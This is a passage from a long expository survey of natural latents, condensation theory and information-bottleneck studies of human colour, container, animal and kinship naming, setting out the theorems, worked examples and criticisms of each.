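$$C = 1 + h(a) - 2h(b), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{1-2a}\right)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a variable that takes one value with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. The mediator is a hidden fair bit, which each observed bit copies with error rate $b$. For bits that agree 90% of the time, $b$ is about 5.3%.

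| How often the bits agree | Recoverable from each alone (Gács–Körner) | Mutual information | Carried by the smallest mediator (Wyner) | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | The shared bit |
| 99% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 | None |
| 90% | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | None |
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | A constant |

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Most pairs of variables, including all ordinary pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, also lack an exact natural latent, so in practice the theory has to rely on approximation.

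Without a natural latent, learners who all minimise the entropy of their latents may still end up with different ones. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, the hidden fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, but a lopsided latent with two values has an entropy of only 0.991 bits, the lowest possible for a two-valued latent that mediates exactly. When it takes its first value, which happens four ninths of the time, both bits are 0. When it takes its second, each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. Its mirror image, with 0 and 1 exchanged, has the same entropy, so learners may settle on either one.

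The first is close to the concept "at least one bit is 1", and the second is close to "both bits are 1". Knowing the value of one leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the other. Two learners with the same data, predictions and pressure towards small latents could therefore learn different concepts.

More observations of the same cause solve most of this problem. Suppose the hidden bit produces many observed bits, each wrong 5.3% of the time, so that any two of them agree 90% of the time. Alice and Bob divide them into two batches. The hidden bit mediates exactly between the batches, and as they grow it also becomes nearly redundant, meaning that each batch alone nearly determines it. One observation leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, three leave 0.05, five leave 0.008 and nine leave 0.0003. An exact natural latent still doesn't exist, because a whole batch could consist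 of errors. But with nine observations in each batch, any mediator between them leaves at most about 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit.

In ordinary life, we get far more evidence that something is a dog than one bark and one wag, so "dog" is more likely to be an approximate natural latent there than in the park example. But the evidence has to be grouped into large enough parts. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a biased die. A single roll gives little evidence about the bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give a good estimate of it, so the bias is an approximate natural latent of the two halves.

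### Agreement on how to divide the data

Two learners who make identical predictions can still have different natural latents if they divide the data differently. Suppose two bits always agree. Alice divides the data into the first bit and the second bit, so her natural latent is the value they share. Bob divides the same data into the first bit and whether the second matches it. The bits always match, so his two parts are independent and his natural latent is a constant. Both latents are exact, but Alice's contains one bit of information and Bob's contains none.

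Chan, Lang and Jenner make this objection in *Natural Abstractions* with an example from physics. In it, two particles are always on the same side of some point, so the position of either one shows which side both are on. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and this description contains no redundant information. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory gives no rule for choosing between them.

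Wentworth replies that the division comes from the world. Physical influences are local, and a learner's senses don't naturally mix the states of patches of space and time that are far apart. Mediation and redundancy depend only on the information in each patch, not on how a learner describes it. This is a good reply for animals and cameras, whose observations come from neighbouring patches. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose data are strings of text with no obvious division into patches.

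The reply also doesn't settle how large the patches should be. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms, though it may be redundant across successive seconds of a video. Two learners that observe the world at very different scales could find different natural latents.

### Agreement on predictions

Real learners never make exactly the same predictions, and a small disagreement can have a large effect. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, from Wentworth and Lorell's own project, gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, but allows a probability of $2^{-50}$ that the output is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the output is noise, but allows a probability of $2^{-50}$ that the channel works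 perfectly.

Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their natural latents are a million bits apart, because Alice's is the entire message and Bob's is empty. Both latents satisfy the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. A longer message could make the gap larger, so no general theorem can guarantee similar natural latents when the divergence between predictions is small.

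But Alice and Bob hold opposite views of the channel, and a single transmission would show who is right. If the channel worked, the match between input and output would give Bob about a million bits of evidence, enough to outweigh his initial 50. Learners with plenty of shared data are therefore unlikely to keep disagreeing in this way. The danger is greater for situations that neither has observed, such as emeralds that nobody examines until after time $t$.

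One partial repair is to construct the latents by resampling. Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message, though they still disagree about which values are likely. This approach extends to other cases, but the error bound grows with the number of variables. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a learner that averages several models. If a latent stays natural however the learner weights the models, it is approximately natural in each of them. In the paper's example, the models describe share prices and the latent is "market conditions". If one model produces random prices, the latent fails the test because it stops being natural once that model has most of the weight. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement on observations, but note that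 a version based on Solomonoff prediction is.

### Other criticisms

In 2023, the main results of Wentworth's programme were the telephone theorem and related work, and one of several objections was that these results applied only in infinite limits. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of a rotating gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise destroys all trace of it long before it could matter in another galaxy, so it would not qualify as an abstraction under a theorem about infinite distance. Soares found that a related theorem needed infinitely many variables, and objected that it therefore did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases.

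Natural latents largely resolve this objection. The theorem above needs only two variables and gives explicit error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell say that a way to handle approximation had been a major missing piece.

One remaining objection, from *Natural Abstractions*, is that information theory ignores the work of computation. A one-way permutation scrambles data in a way that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse. Measured by entropy, someone who has the scrambled version of a message has the whole message, but they can't read it. The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's in the same sense, so the translation could still be too difficult to find or carry out. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed an account of how learners encode their abstractions.

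The theorem also doesn't divide shared information into separate concepts. Distant parts of a gear share both its temperature and its speed of rotation, so the natural latent contains both. One learner might store the two quantities separately, and another might store their sum and difference in suitable units. Each could translate the other's latent perfectly, but only the first would have a concept of temperature. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that none of the results show that natural abstractions are discrete.

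They also found no theorem that learning leads to natural abstractions. The September theorem doesn't show this, since it assumes a learner that already has a natural latent. Soares shared Wentworth's hope that human and machine concepts overlap, but doubted that this gap would close in the way Wentworth expected. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would largely determine which of them it used.

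## How organising information by question leads to shared concepts

A natural latent can mix several concepts together. Compression alone doesn't separate them, and a short code may make them harder to find. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) gives the example of a birdwatcher's diary. Arithmetic coding would turn the whole diary into one number, so to find out whether a starling came on Tuesday, the birdwatcher would also have to decode everything before Tuesday. The shortest program that prints the diary might be no easier to use, because it could as easily be an incomprehensible mess as an elegant scientific theory.

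One cause of the mess is that information rarely comes in whole bits. *Condensation and relevance*, also by Demski (2026), gives the example of a weather record. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 are optimal, and each day has its own digits in the code. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, each day carries about 1.58 bits, and a code can approach that average length per day only by encoding several days together in shared digits.

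Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation measures efficiency differently, by how much stored information a learner must retrieve to answer questions. To retrieve little, a learner must store information in separate, well-chosen pieces. Eisenstat proved that if learners face the same questions and store information efficiently in this sense, one learner's pieces can be translated into another's.

### Notebooks with tags

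Demski describes an information desk whose clerks know every question a guest might ask. They keep the answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with one or more questions. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has at least one matching tag. The aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched, with no limit on shelf space or the clerk's thinking.

Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics, and both subjects use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains the equations, the clerk fetches the explanation twice for a guest who asks both questions. If one notebook covers everything, the clerk fetches the material on populations even for a guest who asks only about fluids. The clerk fetches the least when a third notebook covers differential equations and is tagged with both questions.

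This result depends on guests asking several questions at once. If each guest asked only one, the clerks could do no better than to write a complete answer to each question, and shared notebooks would save nothing. Demski thinks both this assumption and the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag are hard to justify except by the results they make possible.

### The conditioned score

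In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$, known as the given variables. Each notebook is a latent variable $\Lambda_S$, where the scope $S$ is the set of questions that it helps to answer. The latents with question $i$ in their scope must together determine $X_i$. The conditioned score is the cost of answering a set of questions $Q$:

$$\sigma(Q) = \sum_{S \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(\Lambda_S \mid \Lambda_T : T \supsetneq S)$$

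Each term is the entropy of a latent given all the latents of wider scope. The clerk who fetches the notebook on fluids always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the fluids notebook doesn't need to repeat what is in the other.

The score can't be lower than $H(X_Q)$, the joint entropy of the answers, because the retrieved latents determine the answers and so contain at least that much information. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this bound for every set of questions.

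Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example with four bits. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A learner that stores each word separately needs 2 bits per word, so it reads 4 bits to answer a question about two words, although the answer contains only 3. A learner that compresses everything into one four-bit file has to read all 4 bits even for a single word. The perfect condensation stores the topic once, with all three words in its scope, and one further bit for each word. The scope matters as much as the concept, because if the learner stores the topic for words 2 and 3 only, word 1 needs its own copy, and a question about words 1 and 2 again requires reading 4 bits.

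### Clusters of points

A larger example has 36 points on a map, nine in each of four clusters, with the clusters in two groups. Suppose each point's position is given like an address, with the group as the town, the cluster as the street and the point as the house. Specifying the town takes 8 bits, the street within it 6 and the house on that street 5. The whole map then contains 2 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 36 × 5 = 220 bits, and a single point contains 19.

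| Organisation | Cost of the first point | Cost of the last point | Cost of all 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 19 | 19 | 220 |
| Each point stored separately | 19 | 19 | 684 |
| Autoregressive model | 19 | 220 | 220 |
| Single-vector generator | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Group and cluster parameters | 19 | 19 | 220 |

An autoregressive model produces each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. Its first latent affects every point, its second affects every point but the first, and so on. Retrieving the last point therefore requires every latent. A single-vector generator, like many image models, turns one long random vector into the complete map, so every question requires the whole vector. Both need only 220 bits for the whole map, the same as the model with cluster parameters, so total code length gives no reason to prefer any of the three. The amount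 of information needed to answer questions about one or a few points does.

Real clusters are less tidy, and a point gives only an estimate of its cluster's centre. The number of extra bits then equals the uncertainty about the centre that remains after the learner has seen the points the question asks about. If all four clusters also share one of three equally likely shapes, a single point reveals very little about which shape it is. A learner that stores the shape for all 36 points uses up to 1.58 bits more than it needs for a question about one point, but the excess is much smaller for a question about a whole cluster.

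### The objectivity theorem

Suppose that Alice and Bob condense the same given variables, Alice with latents $\Lambda$ and Bob with latents $\Gamma$. Let $\Lambda_{\supseteq S}$ stand for all of Alice's latents whose scope includes every question in $S$. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem concerns these bundles. In a simple form, if neither learner's score is ever more than $\epsilon$ above the lower bound, then

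$$H(\Lambda_{\supseteq S} \mid \Gamma_{\supseteq S}) \le (2|S|-1)\,\epsilon$$

where $|S|$ is the number of questions in $S$. The same bound holds with Alice and Bob exchanged. For perfect condensations $\epsilon$ is zero, so each bundle exactly determines the other.

The proof in the perfect case extends the argument about natural latents. Each of Alice's latents must be a function of any single answer in its scope, since otherwise a question about that answer alone would retrieve more information than the answer contains. Bob can therefore compute her bundle from his latents for the first question in $S$, and again from his latents for the second. The two sets are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents alone must determine Alice's bundle. Repeating this step for each question in $S$ leaves only the latents that Bob uses for all of them. The general approximate theorem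 also allows a slightly larger set of Bob's latents, to include information he has stored under neighbouring scopes.

The theorem matches bundles of latents, but single latents within them may differ. In the example with words, Alice's bit for the first word might distinguish "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while Bob's distinguishes "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Both condensations are perfect, but the two bits agree only half the time. Alice and Bob can translate between them only if they also know the topic.

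A natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, is the special case with a single shared latent. If that latent serves every question and each answer has one private latent for its remaining details, the condensation is perfect and the theorem reproduces the guarantee of translation. Conversely, taken together, the latents that serve two or more questions in a perfect condensation form a natural latent under the looser redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one observation is left out. They also satisfy the stricter condition if everything shared by two or more observations is shared by all of them.

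The map of clusters has no useful natural latent of the stricter kind, because a point in one town gives no information about the other town. Condensation finds six shared variables in the map, two for towns and four for streets. But it separates information only by which questions it bears on, so a gear's temperature and rotation speed would share one latent unless some questions concerned only one of them.

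According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's programme too objective and hopes to explain what learners have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Under the current theorem, however, there is one correct set of concepts, up to equivalence, where a perfect condensation exists.

### When no organisation is good enough

Some data have no perfect condensation, or even a good approximation to one. One example is two fair coin flips and a record of whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, and together they determine the third. Alice stores the two coins and works out the match, so she uses one bit more than necessary to answer a question about only the match. Bob stores the first coin and the match, so he uses one bit more than necessary to answer a question about only the second coin. Both answer every other question with the minimum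 number of bits. Their overall scores are equally good, yet the second coin, which only Alice stores, reveals nothing about the match, which only Bob stores.

The park has a similar problem:

| Organisation | Voice | Tail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Voice and tail stored separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bark learner | 1 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Wag learner | 1.72 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Dog learner | 1.51 | 1.51 | 2.02 |

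If all three questions are equally common, the organisation that requires retrieving the fewest bits on average has no shared concept. Storing "dog" requires the most, because a learner must retrieve a full bit about the animal's kind to answer a question that it only partly helps with. This changes when each question involves more evidence. If each question concerned a batch of nine signs as reliable as these, storing "dog" would require only about 0.008 bits more than the minimum for a question about one batch, and would save nearly a bit on a question about two batches.

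### Concepts that need many observations

The score is too strict for some good concepts, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose every bias is equally likely and the given variables are 1,000 separate flips. Recording the bias to the nearest thirty-second takes 5 bits. This reduces the number of bits needed for a question about all the flips from 1,000 to about 727, close to the minimum of 726, but increases the number needed for a question about one flip from 1 to about 5.7.

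A newer definition, almost perfect condensation, requires only that a latent be recoverable from any sufficiently large set of observations in its scope, rather than from each one alone. As before, sets of latents must be nearly independent given the latents they share. The coin's bias qualifies under this definition. A consistently low conditioned score implies both conditions, but the coin shows that they don't imply a low score. One way to reconcile the score with the conditions is to leave out the part of the excess that comes from questions too small to reveal a concept. The score then no longer simply measures how much information is retrieved, so this kind of condensation still lacks a direct justification in terms of compression.

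A version based on computer programs instead of random variables has a related problem. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of an image of two red squares. A learner stores the image as one string for "red square", one for each particular square, one for the background colour and one for how to combine them. This works well for whole squares but poorly for single pixels. For a random sequence in which 70% of the bits are ones, the method fails to record the 70%, because every stored string must be at least one bit long. A possible fix is for the top string to assign probabilities to the others, so that likely strings take up less than one bit.

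Almost perfect condensation gives a one-to-one match between concepts only if their scopes are far enough apart. In a picture of a tree, a learner might use one latent for the tree's overall shape and others for its branches. A twig causes no trouble, because the tree's shape can be inferred from the rest of the picture. That may not be true of a large limb, so one learner could store a fact about the limb under "tree" and another could store it under "branch". A hundred neighbouring pixels also give less information about the tree than a hundred scattered ones, so the number of observations is a poor guide to how much they reveal.

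A random walk may have no clear gap between scales. For example, a walker takes a million steps, each one pace to the left or right at random. Alice first stores the position at step 500,000, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Bob first stores the position at step 400,000, then at step 700,000, halfway through the remaining steps, and then at step 550,000, halfway between those two. Both methods work because, once you know the position at one step, the path before it gives no further information about the path after it.

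None of Bob's latents is the same as Alice's first one, the position at step 500,000. With no other information, that position has a standard deviation of 707 paces. Knowing Bob's position at step 400,000 reduces this to 316, and also knowing the one at step 550,000 reduces it to 183. A few of his latents together therefore approximate one of hers, with an accuracy that depends on how finely he divides the walk. This is weaker agreement than sharing a concept of "dog", because Bob would need several of his latents to express a statement about Alice's, and could do so only approximately.

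### First tests on neural networks

Condensation describes a good organisation but gives no procedure for finding one. Kirchner computed the score for features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and defined its scope as the word positions with which it shared information.

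On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving over storing each item separately. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis did best on a task in which the model had to recognise a repeated word from a list of 50. The autoencoder used one feature for each of a few words, while principal components split the list into broad groups. Four broad splits give more information about which of the 50 words was repeated than features for a few individual words do.

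These results suggest that the score measures something useful, but they don't test whether learners converge. Kirchner points out that testing the theorem would require finding two sets of features that both score well, perhaps from autoencoders with different random starting points, and checking whether they contain the same concepts at the same scopes. The choice of word positions as the given variables also affected the results. On random passages from the web, no method improved on separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits, possibly because the fifth word of one passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another.

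### Learners with different questions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob share the given variables. They needn't be able to observe the answers directly, as *Condensation and relevance* notes, but both must have the same questions. If Bob's desk handles only questions about fluid mechanics, he has no reason to keep a separate notebook on differential equations. He keeps that information in the same notebook as everything else he knows about fluids.

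When two learners' sets of questions partly overlap, the guarantee still holds for the questions they share. Each learner can merge notebooks whose tags differ only in questions the other never faces, and for perfect condensations the theorem applies to the resulting notebooks. If Alice and Bob share the questions about fluids and populations, they must have translatable accounts of what those subjects have in common. But if they share only the question about fluids, the theorem guarantees only that both can answer it, and they may use different concepts to do so.

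How often each question comes up also matters, unless a perfect condensation exists. In the park, the bark learner's organisation is as good as any for a learner that never has to answer a question about the tail alone, and the wag learner's is as good as any for one that never has to answer a question about the voice alone. Both learners could store their information efficiently and still lack a translation between "barker" and "wagger". Training on many tasks could reduce such differences by giving learners more questions in common, provided the tasks cover the questions that people ask.

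## Human categories as efficient codes

The theorems about natural latents and condensation apply to any learner that meets their conditions, but they don't establish whether people do. The argument from compression to human values requires people's concepts to be among the efficient ones. Researchers can check this using words, because linguists have recorded how speakers of many languages name the same objects. A word is also a lossy code, since someone who hears "red" learns only roughly which colour the speaker saw.

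### Colour names as a code

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, model colour naming as a game. A speaker sees a colour chip and names it, and a listener tries to work out which chip it was. People can't reliably tell similar shades apart, so the speaker's meaning is a probability distribution over chips, centred on the chip $c$ that the speaker saw:

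$$m_c(y) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert y-c\rVert$ is the distance between two chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which colours that look alike to people lie close together. The constant $\sigma$ is a distance at which people can comfortably distinguish two colours. The model also includes a need distribution, which describes how often speakers want to talk about each colour.

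The complexity of a vocabulary is the mutual information between meanings and words, or the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is the mutual information between words and chips, or how much a listener learns about the chip from the word. The best vocabulary minimises complexity minus $\beta$ times accuracy. This is the information bottleneck, with words as the summary and chips as the relevant variable.

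Suppose there are only four colours, all needed equally often. Red looks a little like orange, and green a little like blue, so each meaning gives a probability of 0.8 to the colour itself and 0.2 to its lookalike.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Red or orange; green or blue | 1 | 1 |
| Red or green; orange or blue | 1 | 0.28 |
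| Four words | 2 | 1.28 |

The two-word vocabularies are equally complex, but the one that groups similar colours is far more accurate. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, point out that whenever every meaning has exactly one word, complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word, so a scattered category adds no more complexity than a compact one. Any preference for compact categories therefore comes from the accuracy term, which depends on what looks similar to people.

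Of these four vocabularies, the single word is best when $\beta$ is below 1, the sensible pair of words when $\beta$ is between 1 and about 3.6, and the four words when $\beta$ is higher. With the real chips, raising $\beta$ from 1 produces a series of optimal vocabularies, in which new categories appear at particular values of $\beta$. Plotting the accuracy of each optimal vocabulary against its complexity gives a curve that no vocabulary can exceed.

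### How close real vocabularies come

The data come mainly from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English. They assumed that all languages share one need distribution. Because they estimated this distribution from the naming data, they tested each language against an estimate that excluded that language. On average, the languages were 0.18 bits from the curve, compared with 0.70 bits under an earlier model that measured complexity by the number of common colour words.

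Real vocabularies also resembled the optimal ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference between a language and its matching optimal vocabulary was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier model. Only $\beta$ varied between languages, so this one parameter accounts for much of the variation in how people name colours.

A distance of 0.18 bits means little unless we know how easy it is to get that close. A common test is to rotate a language's categories around the hue circle, so that its word for red might cover oranges, and compare the result with the original. In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) avoid this test because the categories are rotated in one colour system and scored in another. Rotation therefore distorts the categories as well as moving them, and the distortion could itself make them less efficient.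 Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a 2026 study by Imel and Zaslavsky in which efficiency helped distinguish real colour vocabularies from hypothetical variants, and did so better than the categories' compactness.

Language change also provides some evidence. Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, gained colour terms over 40 years, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that it stayed close to the curve throughout. This makes it less likely that the efficiency of present-day vocabularies is a coincidence, though it is only one language.

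### Containers and animals

Colour is unusually convenient to study because scientists already have a good map of how similar different colours look. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, extended the model to household containers and had to build such a map themselves. They used data from 65 Dutch speakers who had sorted pictures of 192 containers into piles, and counted two containers as similar if many people had put them together. Other participants had named the containers in Dutch, French or both.

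To make artificial variants, the researchers kept each language's pattern of word use but shuffled the containers it applied to, 10,000 times per language.

| Monolingual speakers | Distance from the curve | Average for shuffled variants | Difference from the optimal vocabulary | Average for shuffled variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| French | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

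Both languages did better than all of their shuffled variants. Giving all containers equal weight in the need distribution led to similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on estimating need from the names. But shuffling is a lenient test because it breaks up any group of similar objects. A vocabulary could pass just by giving similar containers the same name. Dutch and French are also closely related. The optimal vocabularies for both languages separate *bouteille* from *flacon*, a distinction that French makes but Dutch doesn't.

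For animals, the researchers compared the curve with an order that Cecil Brown proposed, based on 144 languages. In Brown's order, languages first add general terms for fish, birds and snakes, in any sequence, and later add terms for mammals and for "wugs", meaning worms and small insects. The model used 113 kinds of animal, 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed for them, and ratings of how familiar each animal was.

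The simplest useful vocabulary on the curve separated fish from everything else. The next added wugs, and the third split the remaining group into birds and mammals. This roughly matches Brown's order, except that wugs come too early and a snake category never appears. The researchers suggest that features collected from Dutch speakers may be a poor guide to how other societies see animals. Critics have also questioned Brown's data, so the comparison is coarse at best.

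### Concepts without words

Communities develop vocabularies together, but the same theory can be applied to one person learning a concept. Imel and Zaslavsky tested the rate-distortion model described earlier on three classic experiments. The model's two adjustable numbers are the balance between errors about features and errors about labels, and the trade-off parameter $\beta$.

In the first, people learned to sort drawings of rocket ships into two categories. The ships had four features, such as wing shape, each with two versions. Participants then classified a larger set that included the most typical member of one category, which they had never seen. People tend to classify such typical items confidently, and the model reproduced this as long as it assigned each new item to several concepts at once, in proportion to how close the item was to each concept. The best version of the model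 explained 93% of the variation in people's answers.

The second experiment used ellipses that varied in brightness and shape. The model explained 82% of the variation, while older models explain more than 99%. Imel and Zaslavsky argue that their model still scores better on a measure that penalises adjustable parameters, because it has fewer.

The third experiment used six tasks that divided the same objects into categories in different ways, some harder to learn than others. The model got most of the order of difficulty right, requiring more bits for the harder tasks. But it misplaced the second task, which people find easier than the third, fourth and fifth. In that task, the category depends on a combination of two features, and the third is irrelevant. The model probably misplaced it because it gives all features equal weight, whereas people can learn to ignore one.

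The results show that human concepts are consistent with efficient compression. They are weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance, because the model's two parameters were fitted to people's answers in the first two experiments.

### Chains of learners

Neither kind of study shows how categories become efficient. Iterated-learning experiments address this by passing a vocabulary along a chain of people. The first person learns made-up words for some of the objects in a set and then names every object in it. The next person learns from a sample of those answers, and so on.

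*Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two such experiments. In one, five chains of 13 people learned between two and six words for the survey's 330 colour chips, starting from random categories. In the other, 12 chains learned four words for 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. The second experiment matters because participants already had words for colours but not for the circles.

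In both experiments, vocabularies moved towards the curve over the generations and came to resemble the optimal ones. The researchers compared each chain's final vocabulary with 1,000 shuffled versions of it. In each experiment, all but two chains ended with a vocabulary more efficient than every shuffled version. The two exceptions in the experiment with circles had lost all their distinctions.

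The circle experiment also shows people failing to converge. Eight chains ended with words for different angles and two with words for different sizes. The two learners who sorted objects by edibility and by size also diverged, but the people in these chains all had the same objects and the same task.

To score the circles, Imel and colleagues also had to decide how much angle matters relative to size. They gave angle a weight of 0.7, the value that made six of the 12 chains look most efficient. With that weight, the two chains that sorted by size fell short of the curve. Imel and colleagues note that a fixed weight can't explain why efficiency rises over time. But the choice of weight does affect which vocabularies count as efficient.

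### Why efficient vocabularies look human

The vocabularies in these chains stayed informative, which is surprising because the participants never had to communicate and the easiest vocabulary to learn has only one word. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, used neural networks to separate the effects of learning and communication.

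They first showed that efficiency alone does not make a vocabulary human-like. They generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies by choosing central colours at random and making each word more likely for chips near its centre. All were close to the curve, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages. But 38% were unlike any language in the survey.

In the main simulation, a network that names colours learns from 300 examples produced by its predecessor. It then plays a game with a second network, which guesses the colour from the name and earns a reward if the guess is close in CIELAB. After the game, the first network produces examples for the next generation. When the networks only learned from their predecessors, their vocabularies tended to be too simple, and about 6% had one word for all colours. When they only communicated, many vocabularies were more complex than any human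 one. With both processes, the vocabularies were efficient, within the human range of complexity, and more like real languages than the random vocabularies were.

The combined process also changed vocabularies that were already efficient. Carlsson and colleagues started it from the 302 random vocabularies that were unlike any real language. The average difference from the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and efficiency rose slightly. With three-word vocabularies, most runs ended near the human version, even though the theoretical optimum looks different. How easily learners can reach a vocabulary may therefore matter as much as how efficient it is, and learners that change their vocabularies through a different process could end up with different categories.

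Convexity is another possible explanation for human-like categories. A category is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. Human colour categories are largely convex, but so were the random vocabularies. Carlsson and colleagues also tested vocabularies that divide colours into equal bands of hue and ignore lightness. These were convex and easy to learn but not especially efficient.

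Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld studied when efficiency leads to convexity. Across 17,721 real, optimal and shuffled colour vocabularies, the correlation between efficiency and convexity was only 0.30. They then built small artificial worlds, most with objects arranged along a line. When speakers needed to talk about all meanings equally often, the correlation was 0.93. When speakers mostly needed the two ends of the line, it fell to 0.29. When the two ends also had the same meaning, it was −0.95, so the most efficient vocabularies were the least convex. Whether an efficient code is convex therefore depends heavily on what its users need to talk about.

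### Human perception and needs as inputs

All of these models take human perception and human needs as inputs, which limits what they can show about other learners. In the four-colour example, the two-word vocabularies would swap accuracies for a creature that confused red with green and orange with blue, so it would do best with one word for red and green. People and the creature would both have efficient codes, but neither could translate its words into the other's.

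The theory hardly constrains categories when objects are never confused with each other. If every meaning picks out exactly one colour, both two-word vocabularies have an accuracy of 1 bit. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, use a model like this for family members, since people don't mistake one relative for another. They prove that a vocabulary is optimal whenever listeners correctly allow for how speakers use each word, so a language with a single word for grandmothers and nephews would also be optimal on this measure.

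An earlier study of kinship terms by Charles Kemp and Terry Regier avoided this result by measuring complexity as the number of logical rules needed to define the terms. "Mother", for instance, combines "parent" and "female". A single word covering both grandmothers and nephews would need a longer definition, but only because of the basic terms the researchers chose. The same difficulty arises with "green" and "grue".

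Another problem is that the colour model estimates communicative need from the names it is supposed to explain. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tried to separate need from perception. Languages tend to describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones, which Gibson and colleagues (2017) had attributed to people talking more about warm-coloured objects. But when Zaslavsky and colleagues grouped 80 colour chips only by how similar they look, the artificial categories showed much the same pattern.

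They then worked out how often speakers would need to refer to each colour for each vocabulary to be as informative as possible. The needs inferred from the artificial categories fitted real languages poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 between how rarely speakers need a colour and how imprecisely their language describes it. When need was estimated from the colours of foreground objects in photographs, the correlation was 0.83. Since this estimate didn't come from colour names, its fit is good evidence that real vocabularies reflect what people need to communicate as well as how they see colour.

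Some researchers have tried to derive categories with fewer human inputs. The method in *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* finds the colour categories that best identify objects in photographs from their average colour. It had some success in recovering familiar colours, but the objects, such as apples and bananas, were themselves human categories.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour game and found that their vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do. They concluded that efficiency doesn't depend on human biology. That conclusion is reasonable, but Carlsson and colleagues note that the networks' categories sometimes differed from human ones. Similarly, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same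 Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, found that people and 18 vision models both behaved like lossy compressors when shown altered images, but traded errors against bits in systematically different ways.

Efficiency remains a strong constraint even once the inputs are fixed, and this is the best reply to the objection. There are about $10^{254}$ ways to divide 330 chips into six categories, and almost all of them scatter similar colours among different words. Human perception and needs alone don't force anyone to use one of the few efficient ones. The bands of hue also show that compact categories aren't enough to make a vocabulary efficient. If two creatures had the same senses and needs, their efficient vocabularies would therefore be far more alike than chance would suggest, even if they had never met.

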